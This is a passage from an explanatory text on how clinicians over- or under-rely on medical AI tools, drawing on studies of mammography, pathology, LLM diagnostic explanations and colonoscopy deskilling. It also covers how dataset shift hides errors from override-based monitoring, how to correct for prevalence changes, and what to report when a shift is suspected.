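The errors described so far came from following bad advice, but experienced readers may be more vulnerable when the AI fails to flag a problem. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues studied ten readers from the British breast screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The test set contained many cases the AI had got wrong, including 14 cancers it had missed and 14 healthy women it had wrongly flagged.

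On cancers that the AI had missed, mammogram readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often, and that the average fixation was about two hundredths of a second shorter. This fits with complacency, although the differences were tiny.

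Among healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged, the readers unexpectedly recalled fewer with the AI than without it, and their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The AI gave each mark a suspicion score, and low scores may have reassured the readers. On one normal mammogram, the AI marked two areas with a score of 35 out of 100 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers marked something on this mammogram for recall when they read it alone, but only two did so with the AI.

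The researchers suggest that vendors should set thresholds to avoid missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false flags. But extra flags take time to check. Readers spent a median of 25 seconds on mammograms with no flags and 34 seconds on those with four or more. The advice also suits experienced readers best, since the inexperienced readers in the aneurysm study often accepted false flags.

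Looking less at unflagged areas can be an efficient way to read mammograms, as long as the AI rarely misses a cancer. In a Dutch-led study described by RSNA, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, and were more accurate with AI than without it. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that with AI they spent more time on the suspicious areas it had flagged and less on the rest of the breast.

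### Pathologists and a shifted model

Most of these experiments used simulated errors or selected cases that the AI had got wrong. Rosbach and colleagues used a working model whose errors came partly from input shift. They trained it on one collection of breast cancer images and also ran it on images from two others. It was very accurate on about half of the study's images and made substantial errors on the rest.

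Twenty-eight participants, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Laboratories need this number because a genetic test may fail to find a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with the AI's estimates on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

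On average, the participants' estimates were about 14 percentage points from the true value without AI and 12 points with it. The researchers also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a common type of DNA sequencing. Participants switched to the AI's side of that threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct answer in 38, so automation bias occurred in about 7% of all assessments.

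This rate covers all 560 assessments, including many in which the AI was right, so it must have been higher among those where the AI was wrong. But some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway, since pathologists don't always give the same estimate twice. The study had no group that repeated the task without AI.

Rosbach and colleagues also looked for anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to an initial piece of information, such as a number already on the screen. A standard measure is the weight of advice:

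weight of advice = (final estimate − own first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − own first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, sees that the AI says 20% and settles on 30%, the weight is (30 − 40) ÷ (20 − 40), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely. For their main analysis, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all the estimates and found that the final estimate was approximately:

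0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate + a constant

Participants therefore gave the AI's estimates almost as much weight as their own. This isn't necessarily a bias, because averaging is a sensible way to combine two independent and equally good estimates. The AI's inaccurate estimates still had a significant, though smaller, influence, which is more worrying.

Under time pressure, the weight participants gave to the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48. The rate of automation bias stayed the same, but the resulting errors were larger. When participants abandoned a correct answer, their final estimates were off by an average of 28 points, compared with 19 without time pressure. More experienced participants relied less on the AI. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so their confidence would have been a poor guide to whether something was wrong.

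### Explanations from a language model

Language models can give reasons in ordinary prose, which might help doctors spot errors better than the heatmaps that did so little for clinicians using biased models. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked alone. The other three received advice from GPT-4, a model that newer ones have since overtaken, in different formats:

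| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with working alone | Matched the AI's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

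The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Only the improvement with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps radiologists identify errors, but those who saw it were about as likely to give the AI's wrong diagnosis as those who saw only a diagnosis. The evidence is clearer that the list of five diagnoses did badly. The researchers suggest that five options can look complete, so a radiologist may stop considering others.

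The groups also received advice of different quality. GPT-4 was wrong in four cases when it reasoned step by step, five when it gave a single diagnosis and seven when it gave a ranked list. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect in an analysis limited to cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in all three formats. It still did better than the other formats in another analysis that adjusted for the AI's correctness. The explanations may have helped radiologists judge the advice, but some of the improvement could have come from better advice.

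### Correct advice that clinicians reject

GPT-4 alone was more accurate on the 20 cases in that study than any group of radiologists, so the radiologists would have done better by accepting all its diagnoses, including the wrong ones. When its diagnosis was correct, they still gave a different one in 6% to 25% of cases, depending on the format and on whether the explanation was correct.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar gap in an earlier trial with 50 physicians. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression or asked GPT-4 poor questions, but the trial did not measure which.

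Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) counted rejected advice directly in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*. Eleven physicians in Japan read 16 cases, each with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, and another 11 read the same cases without the lists. The researchers chose the cases so that half of the lists included the correct diagnosis. Physicians could write down up to three diagnoses per case. Those with the lists left out the correct diagnosis in 14 of the 88 answers (16%) where it was listed. Harada and colleagues call this an omission error, but by the definitions above it is underreliance. In 26 of their 176 answers (15%), the physicians with the lists wrote down only wrong diagnoses from the list.

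| Share of correct answers | With the list | Without the list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis on the list | 84% | 73% |
| Correct diagnosis not on the list | 31% | 39% |
| All cases | 57% | 56% |

The list seems to have helped when it contained the correct diagnosis and hurt when it didn't, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. But with so few physicians, none of these differences was statistically significant.

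The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study were reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first estimate, whether or not the advice was correct. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, which helps only when the AI is wrong.

How well clinicians use AI advice may depend heavily on how easily they can check it. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that a radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot, while checking a diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as reaching it independently. A doctor who can't check the advice has to rely mostly on their general trust in the tool, and will accept some wrong advice or reject some correct advice. This would explain why AI has helped more with finding cancers than with open-ended diagnosis, but nobody has tested this explanation directly.

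### Deciding before seeing the advice

One way to reduce overreliance is to hide the AI's output until the clinician has recorded a judgement. The clinician then examines the whole image without marks directing their attention, and the AI's number can't influence their first estimate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, recommends a similar approach, in which clinicians form their own hypotheses first, treat the AI's output as one piece of evidence and look into any disagreement. The review does not cite a trial showing that this approach reduces errors.

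Some evidence suggests that requiring physicians to form an opinion before they see AI advice could make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy significantly when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly at all when they saw them afterwards. People may defend an opinion once they have committed to it, so a rule meant to prevent automation bias could increase underreliance.

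Suppose an AI advises doctors on 1,000 patients and is wrong about 50 of them. If the doctors make their own decision before seeing the advice, they avoid 20 errors that they would have made by following wrong advice, but they also reject 30 correct suggestions that would have fixed their own mistakes, so they make ten more errors overall. If the AI were wrong about 100 patients and the doctors behaved the same way, deciding first would prevent about 40 errors and cause about 28, leaving about 12 fewer errors overall.

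If clinicians record a first judgement before seeing the AI's advice, the hospital can also count how often the advice changed wrong answers to right ones, and how often it did the opposite, once the true diagnoses are known. Ordinary override data can't show this because it doesn't record what clinicians who accepted the advice would otherwise have done. Recording a first judgement adds work for each patient, which may be acceptable for a radiologist who already writes a report but less so for a nurse who receives a new sepsis score every 15 minutes.

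### Withholding predictions

Software can also hide only the predictions that are likely to be wrong, a technique called selective prediction. Developers usually evaluate it in simulations, which assume that a clinician who gets no prediction will decide as they would without AI. This assumption did not hold in the 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues. Hiding wrong predictions prevented unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed more necessary treatment than they did without AI.

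The AI in this study assessed three possible causes of breathing failure separately, so it could, for example, show a prediction for pneumonia while displaying "the model defers to you" for heart failure. The researchers suggest that the causes with visible predictions may have come to mind more easily. In an earlier study on wildlife conservation, people saw either the AI's whole output or none of it, and withholding it reduced the harm from wrong predictions. Hiding all three predictions whenever one is doubtful might therefore work better, but it would also remove useful advice.

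The benefits of withholding wrong predictions also varied by profession. Among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 18 points, and withholding them recovered 13 of those points. Among physicians, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 10 points, and withholding them recovered only 2. Missed treatment was 10 or 11 points higher than without AI in both groups. These comparisons were exploratory, and the researchers did not test them for statistical significance.

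Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on which error does more harm. Jabbour and colleagues note that in breathing failure, leaving a condition untreated may be more dangerous than giving an unnecessary treatment. For a disease with a risky treatment and little urgency, unnecessary treatment could be the more dangerous error.

A real system would probably use the model's confidence to decide which predictions to hide, but in Chapagai and colleagues' X-ray study, confidence only modestly predicted errors. A model can assign high confidence to wrong predictions about patients unlike those in its development data, and the software would then show the clinician the predictions it was meant to hide.

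## What reliance does when the data shift

A doctor who closely checks every output of a tool that is usually right will spend most of that time confirming correct advice. Checking less is reasonable as long as the tool stays as accurate as it has been. But a dataset shift can make the tool much less accurate without changing how its output looks, while the doctor keeps the habits of the earlier period. The argument for worrying about this goes as follows:

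1. When a tool has usually been right, clinicians come to trust it.
2. Clinicians who trust a tool check it less.
3. A shift makes the tool less reliable, and clinicians get no notice of it.
4. So the tool makes more errors at a time when clinicians are checking least.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption, which is that clinicians won't start checking more once errors become more common.

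### Evidence for the premises

The evidence that people trust a model more when it has been reliable comes mostly from outside medicine. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) describes large randomized experiments in which laypeople's trust in a model depended on both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, every radiologist saw ten correct suggestions at the start, so the results can't show how much those suggestions mattered.

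Clinicians often don't find out soon, or at all, whether a tool was right. Lu and Yin (2021) studied this situation in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* and found that people relied more on a model if it had agreed with them on decisions they felt sure about. Judging a tool this way could hide a shift. Suppose a new scanner makes an AI worse at reading faint, ambiguous shadows but not at recognizing obvious pneumonia. The AI will still agree with the radiologist on the obvious cases, so it will seem as trustworthy as before.

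Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, found long ago that people check a system less when they trust it. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, draws on this research to warn that people monitor automated systems poorly, especially highly reliable ones. If an AI rarely makes errors, clinicians may become less vigilant and miss the few that occur. AHRQ offers this as a lesson for medicine, not as a measured finding about clinicians.

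Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found a similar effect in an online fact-checking experiment. People put in less effort when the AI made a confident prediction, but they also gave its predictions too little weight overall, largely because they overestimated the accuracy of their own judgement. So people can check less without following the AI blindly. In medicine, *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that wrong AI prompts changed the gaze behaviour of British breast screening readers, who also found fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed. These results are consistent with less checking but don't prove it.

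The premise best supported by medical evidence is that shifts lower reliability without notice. That evidence includes the mammography software upgrade in Scotland. Some shifts are much more obvious, like the one behind the extra sepsis alerts in Michigan. A shift can also make past feedback misleading. *To Err Is AI! Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) points out that a model's accuracy on one dataset doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on a different kind of data. A clinician who has seen the tool do well on last year's patients may therefore misjudge its accuracy on current patients if the data have shifted.

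### A thousand cases

The number of AI errors that go uncorrected depends heavily on the catch rate, the share of errors that clinicians notice and correct. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI advises on 1,000 cases and makes 50 errors, and a data shift then raises the number of errors to 200.

uncaught errors = AI errors × (1 − catch rate)

| | AI errors | Catch rate | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
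| Before the shift | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| After it, with the same checking | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| After it, with less checking | 200 | 30% | 140 |
| After it, with enough checking to prevent any increase | 200 | 87.5% | 25 |

If a shift raises the model's errors from 50 to 200 and clinicians still catch half of them, uncaught errors rise from 25 to 100. A shift can therefore do harm even when clinicians aren't complacent, though complacency makes the harm worse. To keep uncaught errors at 25, clinicians would have to catch 87.5% of errors (1 − 25 ÷ 200) instead of 50%, without knowing that anything had changed.

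The figures also help explain why a hospital might not worry about complacency before the shift. If the catch rate had fallen to 30% while the AI still made only 50 errors, 35 would have got through instead of 25. Few people would notice ten more errors in 1,000 cases. After the shift, the same drop in the catch rate lets 40 more errors through.

### Experiments that changed the data

Experiments can test whether the catch rate falls, stays the same or rises after a shift. In *You'd Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models*, Chiang and Yin (2021) examined the question for covariate shift, the statistical term for input shift. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) examined it in three tasks with 1,296 participants each. Their participants were American crowdworkers, not clinicians, and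 were recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs.

In one task, participants predicted whether a criminal defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release. In another, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, they read a short biography and chose the person's profession from a list of five. The researchers trained the models for the two court tasks only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, and the model for the profession task only on biographies of at least 281 characters. Each participant then judged ten cases within the range of the training data and ten outside it, which were younger defendants or shorter biographies.

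| Share of correct answers | AI, familiar cases | AI, unfamiliar cases | People without AI, familiar cases | People without AI, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating release terms | 68.4% | 55.0% | 60.9% | 55.9% |
| Reoffending | 65.5% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| Profession | 84.1% | 76.6% | 63.5% | 68.4% |

In both court tasks, participants agreed with the AI's wrong predictions less often when the cases differed from its training data. This did not happen in the profession task, where participants agreed with the AI more often on biographies that differed from the training data than on those that resembled it. This may be because a short biography doesn't look like a warning sign.

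The improvement in the court tasks wasn't enough to make people with AI significantly more accurate than the AI alone, even on unfamiliar cases. When participants could change a defendant's details and see how the prediction responded, they found the tool more useful but were no more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that this feature made them focus more on the defendant's age and race.

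These results count against the assumption that people never check a model's advice more when cases differ from its training data. But the experiment was very unlikely to make participants complacent. They saw no more than six practice examples, and half finished in under ten minutes. In the court tasks, the AI was wrong about a third of the time even on familiar cases, so participants had little reason to check it less. A nurse who has received mostly sound advice for a year might respond quite differently.

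There is little clinical evidence on this point. *Augmentation or erosion?* bases its main findings on nine studies, none of which changed the data while clinicians were using the tool. The review was not exhaustive, so such a test may exist elsewhere. Rosbach and colleagues' study of pathologists comes close, since some of the AI's errors came from images unlike those in its development data. The AI's inaccurate estimates influenced the pathologists, but they had not used the tool for long.

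Software could also detect unfamiliar cases. Park et al. (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, measured how much each case differed from the development data and showed this to users as a confidence score. The score helped participants trust only high-scoring results and disregard the rest when making medical decisions. With such a score, people don't have to recognize unfamiliar cases themselves, but they depend on the software to do so.

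### Errors that leave no override

When a clinician accepts a wrong output, nobody records an override. A hospital that uses overrides to judge a tool will therefore miss the errors that reached patients. How much it underestimates the tool's errors depends on the share of wrong outputs that clinicians catch.

Take the same 1,000 cases, and suppose that clinicians also reject 4% of the AI's correct advice. Before the shift, that means 38 mistaken overrides in addition to 25 justified ones. After the shift, the AI gives correct advice in only 800 cases, so there are 32 mistaken overrides:

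| | Before the shift | After it, 50% caught | After it, 30% caught | After it, 12.5% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 25 | 100 | 60 | 25 |
| Correct advice rejected | 38 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| All overrides | 63 | 132 | 92 | 57 |
| Uncaught errors | 25 | 100 | 140 | 175 |

If clinicians keep catching half of the errors, overrides more than double, which gives the hospital a clear warning. If they catch 30%, overrides still rise by almost half, enough to trigger an alarm on a control chart. If they catch only 12.5%, overrides fall slightly below their level before the shift, even though seven times as many errors get through. Greater overreliance therefore increases the harm from the shift and weakens the warning that overrides provide.

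A catch rate of 12.5% would be very low, but it is not absurd, at least in a laboratory. The inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment did not do much better when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

The hospital could draw an even worse conclusion if it counted every accepted output as correct and every override as an AI error. In the example with a 12.5% catch rate, this method would show the AI's accuracy rising from 93.7% before the shift to 94.3% after it, when its real accuracy had fallen from 95% to 80%. The accepted errors might also enter patients' records as diagnoses, and a model retrained on those records would learn to repeat them.

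A steady override rate can therefore mean that the tool is working well, or that both the tool and clinicians' checking of it have got worse. To tell these apart, the hospital needs evidence that doesn't depend on the tool, such as confirmed outcomes or a sample of cases read by someone who hasn't seen the AI's output. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes using disagreement rates as a safety indicator and auditing how well clinicians do without AI, though it says both measures still need validation. Combining them makes sense because the audits would show whether clinicians could still catch the tool's errors if they looked.

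### Checking without the skill to judge

Catching an error takes two things. The clinician has to examine the case independently and then has to judge it correctly:

catch rate = share of errors that the clinician checks × share of those that the clinician recognizes

If clinicians check 62.5% of the AI's errors and recognize 80% of the ones they check, their catch rate is 50%, as in the first row of the thousand-case example. If they later check only 50% and recognize only 60% of those, it falls to 30%. Complacency reduces the share of errors they check, and deskilling, the loss of an ability through reliance on a tool, reduces the share of checked errors they recognize.

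Deskilling is harder to reverse quickly. If the hospital warns these clinicians about a shift and they begin to check every case, they will still catch only 60% of the 200 errors. They will miss 80, compared with the 40 they would have missed with their old skill.

AHRQ gives the example of a radiologist who uses AI to help with diagnoses and gradually becomes less proficient at reading images without it. Software that drafts visit notes poses a related risk. People remember information better if they produced it themselves, so clinicians who no longer write their own notes may remember less about their patients and so be less likely to notice omissions in the draft. AHRQ describes both as possibilities and doesn't estimate how often they occur.

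### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI can help by marking suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

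*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The centres were in a trial that used the AI only on some days, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done in the three months after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

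In examinations done without AI, these doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

A comparison of two periods can't show that the AI caused the drop, because other things changed as well. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. This objection is serious,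 but the doctors' total workload may have risen by less than the number of examinations in the study, because the suspended screening had also been work for the centres. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to settle the matter.

The patients also changed. They were slightly younger, which should have lowered the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should have raised it. The reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases. The drop was largest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates. Unusually high rates are often partly due to chance and tend to be lower when measured again, with or without AI.

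Examinations with AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, which was better than the 22.4% without AI in the same months but worse than the 28.4% before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomized trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison group have become worse at working without it. But the figures would look the same if something unrelated to AI had lowered detection in all examinations after AI was introduced.

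Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months. He thinks they may instead have changed their habits in a way that hurt their performance when the AI was off. It would make little difference to a patient whether the doctor had forgotten how to search or had stopped searching as carefully, but it would matter for the remedy, since a habit is probably easier to change than a lost skill is to regain.

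The average number of advanced adenomas doctors found, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after). But the confidence interval was wide enough to include an increase or decrease of about half, so the study neither shows nor rules out that doctors missed more of these growths.

### Critics and a Norwegian follow-up

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, interpret the drop as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and attend to something else. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel lining. They don't consider this harmful in itself. It becomes unsafe if the hospital fails to preserve the skills that doctors need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading.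 A dataset shift is one way for it to become degraded or misleading, so even on this more favourable reading, the lost practice matters most during a shift.

In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used AI, and they mistook normal bowel lining for polyps more often. Levartovsky and Kopylov conclude that endoscopists may be waiting for the AI's marks instead of searching systematically. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori compare the problem to aviation, where too much automation has weakened pilots' manual flying skills. They call their own study hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials.

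A Norwegian study has since looked for the same effect with a different design. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

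| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After it was removed, neither group's detection differed significantly from what it had been before the AI. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

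This is reassuring, but a moderate loss of skill is still possible. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. The less experienced doctors also had about 17 more months of practice by then than in the first phase, which could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same concern about a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which also found no decline in detection without AI.

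The two studies also address different questions, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers tested them again, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Polish situation is more relevant to dataset shift, because clinicians have to catch a faulty tool's errors while they are still using it. An effect that lasts only while the tool is in use would still be present when the data shift. However, the evidence for such an effect is one before-and-after study whose result has several other plausible explanations.

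### When clinicians abandon a useful tool

Clinicians can trust a tool for too long, but a sudden, visible failure can also make them give up on one that would still help their patients.

Suppose the clinicians in the thousand-case example would make 150 wrong decisions without AI. With the AI after the shift, they make a wrong decision whenever they accept one of its errors or reject its correct advice. If they catch half of its errors, they accept the other 100 and reject correct advice 32 times, for a total of 132 wrong decisions, so abandoning the tool would make things worse. If they catch only 30%, they accept 140 errors and the total rises to 172, so they would do better without it. Whether a damaged tool is worth keeping therefore depends on the people using it as well as on the tool. A hospital would rarely know any of these numbers precisely.

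People may also lose trust over the wrong failures. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) reports that people judge an AI by what humans find easy or difficult. If it fails at something easy for a human, they conclude that it is bad in general, though this doesn't follow. In lab experiments, this distorted participants' beliefs about the AI and could lead them to make poor choices about using it. In a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, unhelpful answers reduced trust significantly more when they were further from what a person might have expected, even though they were no less informative. The experiments weren't about clinicians, who might be more forgiving of a tool they know well, or less forgiving when a patient is at risk.

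If clinicians reason in the same way, their trust could change in the wrong direction after a shift. Suppose a chest X-ray tool starts to flag pacemakers as tumours. Radiologists would easily dismiss such an absurd error, but they might then also ignore the tool's correct flags for broken ribs. Another tool might begin to miss one faint tumour in three. This would do more harm but attract less attention, because radiologists also find faint tumours difficult to detect.

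Abandoning a tool can also be a mistake when the shift affects only some patients, as with Vanderbilt's suicide risk model, which remained useful for its original group.

Distrust also distorts the override rate, but in the opposite direction from overreliance. If clinicians reject nearly everything, the rate stays high whether or not the tool's advice is correct. Even after the hospital repairs the tool, the rate may not fall, because clinicians who dismiss the output without reading it won't discover that it is accurate again.

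## How to respond to a suspected shift

A suspected shift calls for two decisions. The clinician decides how to treat the patient, who may need treatment within the hour whether or not the suspicion is right. The hospital's AI governance committee decides what to do about the tool, which requires evidence from many patients and can take longer. Waiting for the committee delays treatment, but a doctor who works around the tool without reporting the problem leaves colleagues to discover it on their own.

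### What to do for the patient

Suppose that on Monday a hospital laboratory replaces its test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. A sepsis alert uses the result as an input. On Wednesday, the alert appears for a man recovering from a hip operation, and his doctor, Dr Evans, remembers an email about the new test.

She first checks findings that do not depend on lactate. The man has no fever, his blood pressure and breathing are normal, and he is not confused. If he had looked septic, she would have treated him for sepsis at once, whatever was wrong with the alert. The alert may have influenced her judgment, so a colleague who doesn't know about it could give a more independent opinion.

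The AI Incident Database (2026) lists a case from a Nevada hospital in which a sepsis alert appeared for a patient on dialysis. The nurse reportedly objected that giving fluids could cause a dangerous overload, and a physician ordered a different treatment. The staff could see that the usual response was wrong for this patient without knowing why the alert had appeared.

Next, Dr Evans checks the suspect input at its source. The laboratory reported a lactate of 2.7. She takes fresh blood and runs it on the ward's own analyser, which uses a different method and gives 1.9. For a model that reads images, a physician would open the original image and check the patient's name, the side of the body and the machine. For a language model's summary, they would read the original medication list.

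If a physician is still unsure, how much further she goes should depend on the stakes. A possible broken finger can wait until tomorrow for a second reader, but possible sepsis can't wait, so she might start treatment while waiting for another test and stop if the result is reassuring. A second reader should not see the AI's output, because wrong output has misled even experienced readers in experiments.

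Finally, she records her reason: "Alert 14:10. Lactate 2.7 on new test, 1.9 on ward analyser. No fever, normal blood pressure. Not treated, recheck at 16:00." A short reason is also worth recording when a clinician follows the output, because otherwise an accepted error goes unrecorded.

### Why a rough discount is unsafe

Continuing to use the tool but discounting its scores, for example by treating every 60% as a 30%, is unsafe while nobody knows what kind of shift has occurred. The scores may be too low already, in which case a discount makes them worse. They may be wrong only for patients whose data come from one machine, in which case discounting every score makes the others wrong too. And if the tool shows only alerts, clinicians have no score to adjust for the patients it didn't flag.

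A pure prevalence shift is the exception, because Bayes' rule corrects for it exactly. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* notes that this correction requires no new model. A patient's odds of disease are the prevalence odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the patient's findings are in people with the disease than in those without it. A pure prevalence shift changes the prevalence odds but not the likelihood ratio.

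Suppose a tool gives a patient a 30% risk, and prevalence has fallen from 10% to 2%:

- The patient's old odds are 30 ÷ 70, or 0.43, and the old prevalence odds are 10 ÷ 90, or 0.11. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 3.9.
- The new prevalence odds are 2 ÷ 98, or 0.020. Multiplied by 3.9, they give the patient new odds of 0.079.
- The new risk is 0.079 ÷ 1.079, or about 7%.

Multiplying the old odds by the ratio of new to old prevalence odds gives the same answer in one step. For a second patient, with a score of 80%, this method gives 42%. A doctor who halved every score would be about right for the second patient but would estimate the first patient's risk at twice the correct figure.

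The correction can also raise scores. *RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration* describes a model developed on a group where 26% of patients had cancer and tested on one where 48% did. Adjusting for the difference reduced the calibration error. The formula converts a 30% score in the first group to about 53% in the second.

In a larger test, *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a model that detects heart disease from electrocardiograms on 45,878 patients in Boston. The model's average predicted risk of aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, was 40%, but only 5.1% of the patients had it. The scores were too high because they were scaled as if about half of patients had each condition. Adjusting them to the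 prevalence in the training data lowered the average to 4.6%, without requiring any local diagnoses or changing the ranking of patients. The correction worked less well for fluid around the heart, which 0.6% of patients had but for which the average predicted risk was still about 2.2%.

The model also overestimated on its own benchmark data, so the move to Boston did not cause the overestimates. A hospital that finds scores too high should check whether they were ever accurate before concluding that the data have shifted.

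### When the formula gives the wrong answer

Now suppose that prevalence is still 10%, but a new scanner leaves a bright line on some X-rays, and the model treats the line as a sign of disease. Two patients score 30%, but the true risk is 30% for the patient without the line and 5% for the patient with it. Someone who mistook the extra false alarms for a fall in prevalence to 2% would reduce both scores to 7%, which is close to the true risk for the patient with the line but dangerously low for the other. The same problem would arise after a change of assay (a laboratory test), because the change affects only patients who had the test.

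Prevalence rarely changes alone. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* describes a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg that was developed in hospital patients and then tested in general practice. Both sensitivity and specificity were lower there, which a change in prevalence alone cannot explain. The formula also applies only to probabilities, so it can't be used directly on scores with an arbitrary scale.

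These limits make the correction a job for the committee rather than the bedside doctor. The committee can't identify the kind of shift from the scores alone, because a new scanner and a change in prevalence may affect them in much the same way. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) proposes software to distinguish the two. It first compares recent images and scores with older ones. If they differ, it estimates the new prevalence, draws a sample of older images with that prevalence and compares the recent images with that sample. Prevalence explains the shift if the images no longer differ; otherwise, the images themselves have changed.

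### What to report, and to whom

A useful report lets the committee find the affected patients and look for a cause. Dr Evans might write:

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | Since Monday, noticed on Wednesday afternoon |
| Patients | Orthopaedic ward, mostly after operations |
| What the tool did | Nine alerts in three days, usually about four |
| Possible change in inputs | New lactate test since Monday |
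| Example cases | Three record numbers, with the score, her own assessment and what happened next |
| Action taken | Repeated lactate on the ward analyser |

The software should attach the tool's version and the inputs it received to each report, because a busy clinician won't look them up. She doesn't need to prove that a shift has occurred before reporting one, and a report with only two of these entries is better than none.

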